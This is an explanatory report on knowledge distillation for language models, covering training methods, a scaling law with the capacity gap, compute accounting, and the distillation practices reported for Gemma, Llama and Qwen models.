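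| Word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push in ordinary training | Push in distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| tea | 0.35 | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.10 |
| soup | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Ordinary training lowers the probability of "coffee" exactly as much as that of "piano", although "coffee" is the most likely word and "piano" is implausible as something to stir milk into. Distillation raises the probability of both drinks, lowers "soup" a little and lowers "piano" the most, so the student gets information about all four words from one sentence. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities would be about 0.43, 0.34, 0.17 and 0.06, which gives "soup" and "piano" more weight in the loss.

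If the teacher's probabilities are right, ordinary training would eventually teach the student the same ones. "Coffee" would come next 55% of the time, so its score would get a push of +0.75 in 55% of cases and −0.25 in the other 45%. The average is +0.30, the same as in distillation. But because the individual pushes vary so much, the student has to see many similar sentences before they average out.

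### Matching probabilities during pre-training

To distill in this way, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities for every token of the training text, and the two models normally have to share a vocabulary. The teacher can run alongside the student, or it can process the text once beforehand so that the developer can reuse the stored probabilities for several students. Storage is a serious obstacle to the second method. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the full probabilities for a trillion tokens would take up 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary.

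Keeping only the most probable tokens distorts the target. In the example, keeping the top two words would teach the student that "coffee" has a probability of 0.61 and that "soup" is impossible. Anshumann and colleagues distilled a 3-billion-parameter teacher into students with 300 million parameters. Ordinary training gave a loss of 2.81, and distillation with the full probabilities gave 2.75. With only the twelve most probable tokens, the loss was 2.87, worse than without distillation. When they instead drew about twelve tokens at random, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, the loss was again 2.75. Random draws match the teacher's probabilities on average and sometimes include rare words. Busbridge and colleagues fixed the problem differently, by keeping the top 128 tokens and mixing in some of the ordinary next-token loss.

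Developers can also save the probabilities that a large model produces during its own training, so they don't have to run it again later. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, for students of 1.9 billion parameters, probabilities saved late in the teacher's training helped slightly, but less than those from the finished teacher.

### Training on text the teacher writes

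Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences. Computing that loss exactly would mean summing over every possible sentence, which no computer can do, so for each source sentence they used a single translation to which the teacher gave a high probability. They trained a teacher, had it translate all the source sentences in the training set, and trained the student on those translations with the ordinary next-token loss. Their best student ran ten times as fast as the teacher with little loss in quality. The method worked even though the chosen translation accounted for only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability, on average, for German to English.

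Training the student requires only text from the teacher, so the two models can have different vocabularies. Anyone who can query a model can train a student on its answers, even if the model's owner keeps its parameters and probabilities secret. The text can also include reasoning traces. The AI company Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on traces that a 32-billion-parameter model had written for 400,000 prompts. The student then scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, according to the company's *On-Policy Distillation*.

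If the teacher picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, training on its text has on average the same effect as matching the probabilities directly. In the example, "coffee" would follow in 55% of the teacher's sentences. Kim and Rush's method instead always uses one of the teacher's most probable translations. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this method as distillation at a temperature close to zero, where the most likely sentence gets all the probability.

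A student trained only on the teacher's text may continue poorly after its own mistakes. An early error takes it into a situation that the teacher's text never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a result from imitation learning that the total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the text's length. The problem is therefore more serious for a long reasoning trace than for a one-line translation. Thinking Machines also warns that students can learn to imitate the teacher's style and confidence without matching its accuracy.

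### Scoring text the student writes

On-policy distillation addresses the problem of unfamiliar mistakes by training the student on text it generates itself. The teacher assigns probabilities at each token of that text, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities produce large penalties at the words where the student starts to go wrong, but almost none at the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the earlier text.

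*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with older forms of distillation on students with 77 million to 800 million parameters. Averaged over the students, it improved on the starting model 2.1 times as much as the older forms did for summaries, 1.7 times as much for translation and 1.9 times as much for arithmetic problems. Thinking Machines used the method to raise its 8-billion-parameter student's score on the AIME test from 60% to 70%.

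The teacher must provide probabilities and be available throughout training, since the student's text changes as the student learns. The teacher only has to process that text, which takes one pass, whereas generating text takes a pass for every token. The student must already be able to generate passable text, so developers use this method after pre-training. Song and Zheng add that even a strong teacher can give bad guidance when continuing from a student's error.

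On-policy methods often use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models. The ordinary (forward) version heavily penalizes a student for giving low probability to tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. A student too small to copy the teacher exactly then spreads its probability widely, and sometimes produces text the teacher almost never would. The reverse version penalizes the student for those unlikely tokens, so its text stays closer to what the teacher might produce but is less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the task. For pre-training, Busbridge and colleagues got a clearly lower loss with the forward version (2.42, versus 2.70 with the reverse).

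### Pruning a large model and repairing it

A student can start as a pruned copy of a larger model instead of from random parameters. The developer removes whole layers or makes each layer narrower, then uses the original model as the teacher to restore the lost performance. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes model families in which only the largest member is trained from scratch. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), recommends retraining the pruned model with the distillation loss alone. If many layers have been removed, the paper recommends matching the teacher's internal activations as well as its output. The paper's pruned 8-billion-parameter model needed a fortieth of the tokens used to train an earlier model of the same size.

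Pruning requires the most access to the teacher, because the developer needs its parameters. The student benefits from the teacher's training both through the parameters it keeps and through the probabilities it learns from. A token count that covers only the retraining after pruning is therefore a poor measure of the training behind the finished model.

### Why distillation works

Hinton and colleagues emphasized the information in the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers, which Hinton called "dark knowledge". A classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is far higher than the chance of its being a carrot. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set after ordinary training and 74 after distillation from a larger network that made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's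 training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. They chose the size of the correction using the test set itself, which inflates the result somewhat, but the student must have learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

Another explanation is that the teacher's probabilities are less noisy than single tokens, as in the "coffee" example. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, proved a version of this for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The student reaches the same solution with or without a teacher, but it learns more efficiently with one, and the advantage grows with the randomness of the labels. Their main proof assumes that the teacher's probabilities are the true ones,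 which is not the case for any language model.

Some of Anshumann and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. After 10 billion tokens, the distilled 300-million-parameter student's loss was 0.06 lower than the ordinary student's. After 100 billion, the distilled and ordinary students had the same loss, although the distilled one still did slightly better on other tests. If distillation mainly speeds up learning, heavy overtraining should remove much of its benefit.

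Less noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Labels for handwritten digits contain hardly any noise, yet distillation still halved the errors. Text sampled from a teacher is about as random as human text, so a student that learns from it must gain in some other way, perhaps because the teacher writes out steps that people usually skip. Less noise also doesn't explain why a better teacher can produce a worse student, as Busbridge and colleagues found.

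Distillation may also act as regularization, keeping the small model from fitting accidents in its training data. Label smoothing, a common form of regularization, takes a little probability away from the correct answer and spreads it evenly over the others. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that this amounts to distillation from a teacher that gives every answer the same probability. Since smoothing can help, some of the benefit of distillation may not depend on what the teacher knows. In their review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) count regularization among the likely causes of that benefit. Regularization is a weaker explanation for pre-training, where a model may see each text only once and has little chance to overfit, and it can't explain how the small network recognized 3s.

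None of these explanations is settled, and Busbridge and colleagues note the lack of consensus. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a common mechanism. A student's output depends on interactions between parts of the input, and the paper proposes that distillation suppresses most of these interactions while keeping the most important ones. There may be no single cause, since matching probabilities and training on reasoning traces give the student quite different information.

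### Where distillation becomes synthetic data

The last step of Kim and Rush's method is ordinary training on a dataset that a model generated. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) accordingly treats the method as a way of adding training data. Text that a teacher generates for a student is synthetic data, and training the student on it is also distillation.

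Distillation and training on synthetic data overlap only partly. A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities on human text uses no synthetic data. A model that trains on its own solutions, after a program has checked them, uses synthetic data but has no separate teacher. When a large model rewrites web pages as clean prose, the wording comes from the model but many of the facts come from the original page. A developer may also use a large model only to pick out good pages. The student then trains on none of the large model's words or probabilities, although the selection depends on what the large model learned.

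The number of models counted as distilled depends on how distillation is defined. Counting only students trained to match a teacher's probabilities is a clear rule, but it excludes models trained on a larger model's reasoning traces. If all training on model-written text counts, those models are included, but so are models whose developers used a larger model only to clean up some web pages. Developers' own labels don't reliably separate these cases, because "synthetic data" and "distillation" can describe the same dataset.

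Even a clear case of distillation may not involve a larger model. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as the solution to the problem. This student has no large teacher whose training compute could be missing from its total. A student trained on a larger model's text does have such a teacher, even if its developer calls the text synthetic data.

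## Controlled experiments on distillation

Researchers can't tell from a finished model such as Gemma 3 4B how much distillation contributed, because its developers also changed the data, the design and the length of training. A controlled experiment compares a distilled student with a model of the same size trained on text in the ordinary way. In the largest such study, from Apple, Busbridge and colleagues used 697 distillation runs and 73 ordinary ones, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens.

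All the models trained on C4, a collection of English web text. Each teacher trained on a different part than its students did, so the students gained nothing from text the teacher had already seen.

A student's loss could depend on its own size and training length, and on those of its teacher. To measure the effect of the student's size and training length, Busbridge and colleagues used six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They distilled students from each teacher at four fixed compute budgets, training the larger students for less time. They then fixed the students at four sizes, from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and varied the teachers within four compute budgets. Finally, to cover as wide a range as possible, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes, each trained for at least four different lengths.

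### The distillation scaling law

In the runs with fixed students, two teachers with the same loss produced equally good students, even when one teacher was large and briefly trained and the other was small and trained for a long time. The teacher's loss, the student's size and the number of tokens the student trains on are therefore enough to predict the student's loss.

Busbridge and colleagues start from a formula for ordinary training, which has the Chinchilla form with an extra exponent:

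L₀ = 1.220 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452

Here N leaves out the parameters that only convert tokens to and from the model's internal representation. The losses aren't comparable with those from the Chinchilla formula, because the text is different. For a student with N parameters that trains on D tokens with a teacher whose loss is L_T, the loss is

L_S = L_T + G × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

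where

G = L_T^(−2.549) × [1 + (L_T/(1.315 × L₀))^11.1]^(−47)

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The part in parentheses shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text, so a student with unlimited size and training text would match the teacher's loss. G measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, which depends on how the teacher's loss compares with L₀, the loss the student would have reached in ordinary training. When the teacher's loss is only slightly below L₀, G is small and the student copies the teacher closely. G rises as the teacher improves, and the student falls further behind. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

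### When a better teacher makes a worse student

In this formula, lowering the teacher's loss lowers the target but increases the shortfall, and beyond some point the shortfall grows faster than the target falls. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The table applies the published constants to a student with 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary training would give this student a loss of 2.191. The middle column gives the size each teacher would need to reach its loss if it trained at the compute-optimal ratio.

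| Teacher's loss | Parameters of a compute-optimal teacher | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.5 billion | 2.231 |
| 2.1 | 4.5 billion | 2.185 |
| 2.0 | 8.6 billion | 2.172 |
| 1.9 | 18 billion | 2.177 |
| 1.8 | 43 billion | 2.192 |
| 1.7 | 120 billion | 2.210 |

The best teacher has roughly nine times as many parameters as the student. A teacher with 120 billion parameters produces a worse student than training without a teacher. The last three rows extrapolate beyond the largest model in the study, and differences of less than about 0.02 are within the formula's error, so the exact optimum is uncertain. But Busbridge and colleagues also saw students eventually get worse in their actual runs as the teachers improved, while the KL divergence between teacher and student kept growing.

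They prove that this can happen in a much simpler setting. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of many fixed components, and a model can use only the first few of them. The teacher can use more components than the student, but both have a limit on the total size of their weights. When the teacher gains access to another component, it has to reduce its weights on the earlier ones to stay within the limit. The student can't use the new component, so it learns only the reduced weights, which are too small. The student's error eventually rises as the teacher's falls.

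Small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle behaved the same way. A student improved as its teacher grew, then got worse as the teacher grew further. It also got worse when a teacher of fixed size trained on too much data. Because the teacher's size and training data both matter, the formula compares losses instead of parameter counts. Under an earlier rule of thumb, the best teacher's size is proportional to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues recover that rule as a special case, for teachers trained at the compute-optimal ratio.

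A student larger than its teacher sometimes reached a lower loss than the teacher, but only when trained on a limited amount of distillation text. With more text, the student learned to imitate the teacher fully, including its mistakes, and its loss rose back toward the teacher's.

### Four ways to count the teacher

Whether distillation saves compute depends on how much of the teacher's compute one counts. With S for the student and T for the teacher, the total is approximately

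6 × N_S × D_S + u × 2 × N_T × D_S + v × 6 × N_T × D_T

The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher over the student's text and training the teacher. Setting u and v to 0 or 1 leaves out or includes the teacher's costs, which gives four scenarios. (Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count than the 2N rule.)

In an example the size of their experiments, a student with 1 billion parameters is distilled on 20 billion tokens from the 8.6-billion-parameter teacher in the table, which would have trained on about 146 billion tokens. The student reaches a loss of 2.277. With ordinary training, it would need about 58 billion tokens and 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach that loss.

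| What is counted besides the student's training | When this makes sense | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The teacher exists and its probabilities are already stored | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Running the teacher | The teacher exists but must process the student's text | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Training the teacher | A new teacher's stored probabilities will serve many students | 7.7 × 10²¹ |
| Both | A new teacher will serve one student | 8.0 × 10²¹ |

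Distillation takes about a third as much compute as ordinary training, excluding the teacher's compute. It takes more than ordinary training when the total includes the teacher's passes over the text, and more than twenty times as much when the total also includes the teacher's training.

The example uses the same teacher throughout, which puts distillation at a disadvantage, because a developer whose compute budget had to cover the teacher would choose a different one. Busbridge and colleagues therefore searched for the best teacher and the best division of compute in each scenario.

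When the compute budget doesn't have to cover the teacher, the developer picks the teacher that gives the student the lowest loss and spends the whole budget on training the student. Distillation then beats ordinary training up to some budget, which is higher for larger students.

When the developer counts the compute for running the teacher but not for training it, the teacher should be small and heavily overtrained. Such a teacher takes less compute per token, and its long training is left out of the total. In the example, a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would give the student a loss of 2.287. Distillation would again take less compute than ordinary training to the same loss, with a total of 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP compared with 3.1 × 10²⁰. Overtraining therefore reduces the compute needed to use a model as a teacher for the same reason that it reduces the compute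 needed to serve it to users.

When the developer trains the teacher but reuses its stored probabilities, the best teacher is a compute-optimal one, since a smaller model no longer saves compute on running the teacher. The teacher's share of the compute budget falls as the budget grows, because improving the teacher takes less compute than training the student long enough to benefit.

When the compute budget covers both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is close to compute-optimal at small budgets and overtrained at large ones. It ends up only slightly larger than the student. For students below about 3 billion parameters and a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, most of the compute should go to training the teacher. At 10²⁵ FLOP, most should be split about equally between training the student and running the teacher, with much less for training the teacher.

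Even with these choices, distillation never beat ordinary training when the compute for training the teacher was included. A developer who wants one good small model and has no teacher should train it directly. Distillation can still save compute overall if the teacher also serves users or teaches a family of students. In the example with stored probabilities, the savings from about 33 similar students would equal the compute spent on training the teacher.

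### Why ordinary training catches up

Even if the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation's advantage disappears when the student trains for long enough. For the 1-billion-parameter student, distillation from the 8.6-billion-parameter teacher lowers loss by 0.098 at 20 billion tokens and by 0.019 at 250 billion. At 2 trillion, the formula gives almost the same loss with the teacher (2.125) as without (2.127).

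Busbridge and colleagues argue that this had to happen. A model's size and design determine which patterns it can represent, whether or not it has a teacher. With unlimited text, ordinary training finds the best predictions the model can represent, so distillation can at most match it. A student with the wrong teacher does worse, because it learns that teacher's errors or can't copy the teacher well. The form of their equation doesn't guarantee that distillation and ordinary training reach the same limit, but they found that the fitted version gave about the same limit for students of 100 million to 100 billion parameters, provided each student had the best teacher for it.

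This argument also explains why larger students benefit up to higher budgets. A small model gets close to its limit after relatively little training, while a large one is still far from its limit at the same budget, so a teacher that speeds up learning can help it more. Training the 1-billion-parameter student on 250 billion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. With that budget, a 4-billion-parameter student could train on 62.5 billion tokens, and the same teacher would lower its loss by 0.038, twice as much as for the smaller student. Larger students also need better teachers. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students on 20 tokens per parameter, every teacher they tried helped the 198-million-parameter student, but only the teachers with the largest training budget helped the 1.82-billion-parameter one.

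They give a similar reason why distillation does worse than ordinary training when the teacher's training compute is counted against a single student. Ordinary training directly maximizes the probability the model gives to real text, so it would be surprising if a developer could do better with the same compute by first training another model and then imitating it. This argument is good but not a proof, because maximizing the probability of the training text is only guaranteed to give the best model when there is plenty of text and enough compute to find the maximum. A finite training run could in principle benefit from training a teacher first, and the evidence that it doesn't comes from the experiments.

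The results count against the idea that distillation explains Gemma 3 4B's efficiency. For a student with that model's 4 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the fitted formula predicts a loss of 1.93 both with the best possible teacher and with no teacher. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, to eight times as many tokens as the longest runs and a different kind of text. Either heavily overtrained students gain little from matching a teacher's probabilities, or they gain in ways that loss on web text doesn't measure.

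Busbridge and colleagues suggest that a developer could begin with distillation, which speeds up early training, and then switch to ordinary training to reach the lowest loss. They leave this for future work.

### What the Apple experiments leave out

The study measures loss on C4, but people use models for other tasks. The students' scores on tests of common sense and simple knowledge closely followed their loss. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (a broad knowledge test), most of the models did little better than chance, so the study can't show whether distillation improves reasoning. C4 was also too small for the longest runs, which had to repeat some of it. Earlier work found that up to four repetitions do little harm in ordinary training, but nobody had checked whether this holds for distillation.

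The students never trained on text that a teacher had written. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad conclusions to hold for such text, but they say they can't be sure. The theoretical argument is weaker there. If a teacher writes out solution steps that web pages leave out, the student is learning from different text, and ordinary training on the original pages need not lead to the same result, however long it continues. These experiments don't cover Thinking Machines' student, which learned from reasoning traces.

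One of their tests does bear on training with generated text. They trained students only on the token that the teacher considered most likely, discarding the other probabilities. These students became overconfident. Their top choice was right less often than the probability they gave it, and training on more tokens made this worse. Students trained on the full probabilities did not have this problem. Developers who train only on the teacher's most likely text may run into the same bias, but text sampled at random from the teacher's probabilities should avoid it.

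### A test with benchmark scores

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) at Princeton later tested some of these conclusions on a wider range of measures. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8 billion parameters on between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens. They distilled each into a student with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. They tried six weights for mixing the distillation loss with the ordinary loss and reported the best result for each measure. The baseline was the same student trained on the same tokens without a teacher.

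They measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on held-out text from the same collection and on 11 other collections, including code, legal cases and mathematics. They also ran 15 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage improvement over the baseline for some of the teachers.

| Teacher | Perplexity on the same kind of text | Perplexity on other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
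| 0.7 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | −1.2 | −0.5 | +1.3 |
| 1.7 billion, 50 billion | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | +3.3 | +7.6 | +4.3 |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | +3.2 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| 8 billion, 100 billion | +4.2 | +8.9 | +3.2 |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | +4.0 | +7.2 | +2.8 |

The capacity gap shows up here too. Training the largest teacher on 300 billion tokens instead of 100 billion made it a much better model but a slightly worse teacher on every measure. Lu and Liu also confirm that the teacher's loss alone predicts the student's improvement on the same kind of text, at least when the distillation loss has a high weight.

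This rule failed on other text. Among teachers with the same loss, the smaller ones, which had trained on more text, produced better students. These teachers may have learned a wider range of material than a loss measured on one collection of text reflects. Developers who choose a teacher by its loss, as Busbridge and colleagues recommend, could therefore choose the wrong one.

The two studies also differ on mixing the losses. Lu and Liu generally got better results from a mixture than from the teacher's probabilities alone, while Busbridge and colleagues saw little difference unless the teacher was weak. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the teacher's strength also mattered in Lu and Liu's experiments. The best weight for the distillation loss was 0.2 for most of the weakest teachers and usually between 0.6 and 1 for the strongest.

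Lu and Liu emphasize that even weak teachers can help. The evidence is good for teachers that had the same design as the student and were trained on the same amount of text, because all three measures improved at all four student sizes. The evidence is much weaker for teachers that were both smaller than the student and trained on less text. The 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion tokens improved the student's benchmark average but worsened both kinds of perplexity.

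That average is noisy. Lu and Liu trained two ordinary models with 3.8 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each, one as a teacher and one as a baseline. They scored 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of about 1.7%. That is larger than the improvement attributed to the weak teacher, and about as large as the gap between the best and worst teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, excluding the smallest. Choosing the best of six weights for each measure also makes all the gains look a little larger than they are. The perplexity results are more reliable, since the two ordinary models had almost identical perplexities.

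The comparison matches the number of tokens and ignores the teacher's compute, but the study's scores allow a rough check that includes it. Training an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens instead of 50 billion raised its benchmark score from 40.1% to 41.9% and lowered its perplexity on the same kind of text by 6%, which is about as good as the result from the best teacher. The additional 30 billion tokens take 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while running the 8-billion-parameter teacher over the student's 50 billion tokens takes 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the teacher's training.

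The teacher with 1.7 billion parameters takes much less compute to run. But after 300 billion tokens it scored 43.2%, better than any of its students of the same size, so a developer who had it would have little reason to train one of those students. Although Lu and Liu weren't trying to test the accounting, their results support Apple's conclusion that distillation saves compute only when someone else has supplied most of the compute to train the teacher. Lu and Liu trained the students on only 6 to 71 tokens per parameter, so their experiments don't test whether benchmark gains survive heavy overtraining.

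### When text is scarce

Apple's theoretical argument assumes that the student can always train on more fresh text. Older experiments on images suggest that this assumption matters. Beyer and colleagues (2022) found that distillation worked best when the student trained for a very long time, which seems to contradict Apple's results. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple don't know the reason, but they point out that the image models trained on a small set of examples many times, while their students rarely saw the same text twice.

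*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a language-model experiment with a similar shortage of data. A teacher with 300 million parameters trained on about 209 million tokens of real text and then generated new text. A student of the same size trained on equal amounts of generated and real text, going over the real text 16 times. The student reached a loss of 3.44, well below its teacher's 3.71. A second student trained on the same total number of tokens, all of them generated, and reached a loss of 4.07.

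The student beat a model of its own size trained on the same pages, but only when it had the real text. Without that text, it could at best have matched its teacher, and it fell far short. The two students trained on the same number of tokens, but the teacher didn't get the same compute, so the comparison doesn't measure a saving in FLOP. It does show that a student can outperform its teacher without help from a larger model. This matters most for developers who are shorter of good text than of compute, because they can't simply train on more pages instead of using a teacher.

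## What developers report about Gemma, Llama, Qwen and other small models

In the controlled experiments, a teacher helped less the longer its student trained. Developers of small models nevertheless tend to combine distillation with very long training. The table lists ten small models from Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). The developers reported the token counts, and the compute is estimated with the 6ND rule, which covers only the student's training.

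| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Distilled from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | No teacher |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2024 | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 770 | 3.1 × 10²² | A larger model, not named |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | 870 | 4.4 × 10²³ | Apparently Gemma 2 27B |
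| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 1.2 billion | Up to 9 trillion | 7,300 | 6.6 × 10²² | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, after pruning |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 9.6 × 10²² | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B |
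| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 3 billion active, 30 billion in all | 36 trillion | 12,000 (active) | 6.5 × 10²³ | Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2026 | 2.3 billion effective | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Gemini 3 models wrote some of its data |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | 12 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Gemini 3 models wrote some of its data |

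Of these models, only Llama 3 8B was trained without a teacher model. Gemma 2 2B has the lowest known ratio of training tokens to parameters, but even that is nearly forty times the Chinchilla ratio, and Qwen3-0.6B's is 3,000 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### Gemma 2 and its successors

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) reports that small models had improved mostly through longer training, and that the latest ones needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by a percent or two. Google's team therefore turned to distillation, hoping that a teacher's probabilities could substitute for text the team didn't have. It distilled the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and trained the 27-billion-parameter model without distillation.

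This affects the comparison between Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 2 27B, since only the smaller model had a teacher in pre-training. But the larger one was distilled in post-training, when a still larger model generated most of the example answers for the Gemma 2 models and scored text they had generated.

The team's main experiment compares two 2-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, one with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and one without. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the other averaged 60.3. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter teacher lowered the perplexity of students with 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters by 2 points each. The largest student's perplexity fell from 17 to 15, a drop in loss of about 0.12, but because the perplexities are rounded, the actual drop could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.19.

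These gains are much larger than the Apple study would suggest. The formula from Busbridge and colleagues predicts that even the best teacher would lower the loss of a 2-billion-parameter student trained on 500 billion tokens by only about 0.014. Google's teacher may have learned from more or better text than its students did, which could explain the difference. Busbridge and colleagues ruled this out in their own study by training teachers and students on the same collection, but the Gemma Team doesn't describe how it trained the teacher. It also doesn't name the three benchmarks.

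The experiment also compares models trained on the same number of tokens, not with the same compute. Running the teacher over 500 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training the student takes 6 × 10²¹, so with the same total compute, the same model could have trained without a teacher on more than twice as much text. Google trained the released 2-billion-parameter model on four times as many tokens as the experimental one, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the 7-point gain remained after that much training.

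The Gemma Team's second piece of evidence is weaker. Gemma 2 2B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, averaged 48.7 over a wide set of benchmarks, while its predecessor, trained on 3 trillion, averaged 44.2. The team says this confirms the value of distillation, but it also changed the network's design between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect.

With Gemma 3, Google extended distillation to every size, including the 27-billion-parameter model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes a version of the random sampling that Anshumann and colleagues recommend, with 256 tokens drawn at each position. The models learned from a large teacher again in post-training. The report's one experiment on distillation compares a small teacher with a large one, and the large one produced the better student only when training was long. The team suspects that small teachers did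 better in other studies because the regularizing effect of a worse teacher can outweigh the benefit of a better one. If so, heavily overtrained students can use stronger teachers than the Apple formula suggests. The experiment doesn't show how either student compares with one that had no teacher.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with the thinking mode as the main addition to post-training. Google has not kept distillation for all of its small models, though. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes models adapted from Gemma 3 into a design with separate parts for reading and writing text. The developers tried pre-training with and without distillation. For the smaller models, the choice of training task made a more consistent difference than distillation did. They dropped distillation because loading the extra data added too much overhead.

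### Llama 3 8B and the pruned Llama 3.2 models

Llama 3 8B is the best example of overtraining without a teacher. Meta released it in April 2024 and put the compute-optimal amount of text for a model of this size at about 200 billion tokens. The company said that the model was still improving after 15 trillion, and that each doubling of the text brought a roughly constant gain. The model trained on web pages themselves with the ordinary next-token loss, though Meta used Llama 2 to label examples for the filters that selected those pages.

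The Gemma Team compared Llama 3 8B with its own models on eight benchmarks, taking Llama's scores from Meta or a public leaderboard. Gemma 2 9B averaged 70.2 and Llama 3 8B averaged 61.9, although Gemma 2 9B took only about 60% as much compute to train, not counting the teacher. The teacher may not explain all of this lead, because the older Gemma 7B averaged 62.4 after training on 6 trillion tokens without a teacher. At least on these tests, Google was therefore already getting about the same scores as Meta from less than half as much text before it used a teacher.

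Meta made the smallest models in its next series differently. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company pruned Llama 3.1 8B in a single step to make the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models, then trained them with the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets.

Meta's model card *LLaMA 3.2 1B* is unusual in listing the teachers' running time. Training took 370,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour) for the smaller student and 460,000 for the larger. Computing the teachers' probabilities for both students took another 86,000 GPU hours in total.

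These hours are far higher than the 6ND rule would suggest. The Nvidia H100s used can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 370,000 hours at full speed would be enough for 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the rule, the 1-billion-parameter model needed 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 5% of that. The figure for the 3-billion-parameter model is 10%, whereas 40% to 60% is typical in training. Small models use large chips inefficiently, and loading the teachers' stored probabilities may have slowed the work, as it did for the T5Gemma 2 developers. The hours could also include work other than pre-training. Estimating GPU time from the FLOP count would therefore give considerably fewer hours than were reported for these models.

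The teachers' GPU-hours also limit how much of the text the 70-billion-parameter model can have processed. Processing all 9 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 16-bit precision, 86,000 GPU-hours at full speed provide only 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model can have processed at most a quarter of the text, and probably a good deal less. The 8-billion-parameter teacher could have processed all of it in that time.

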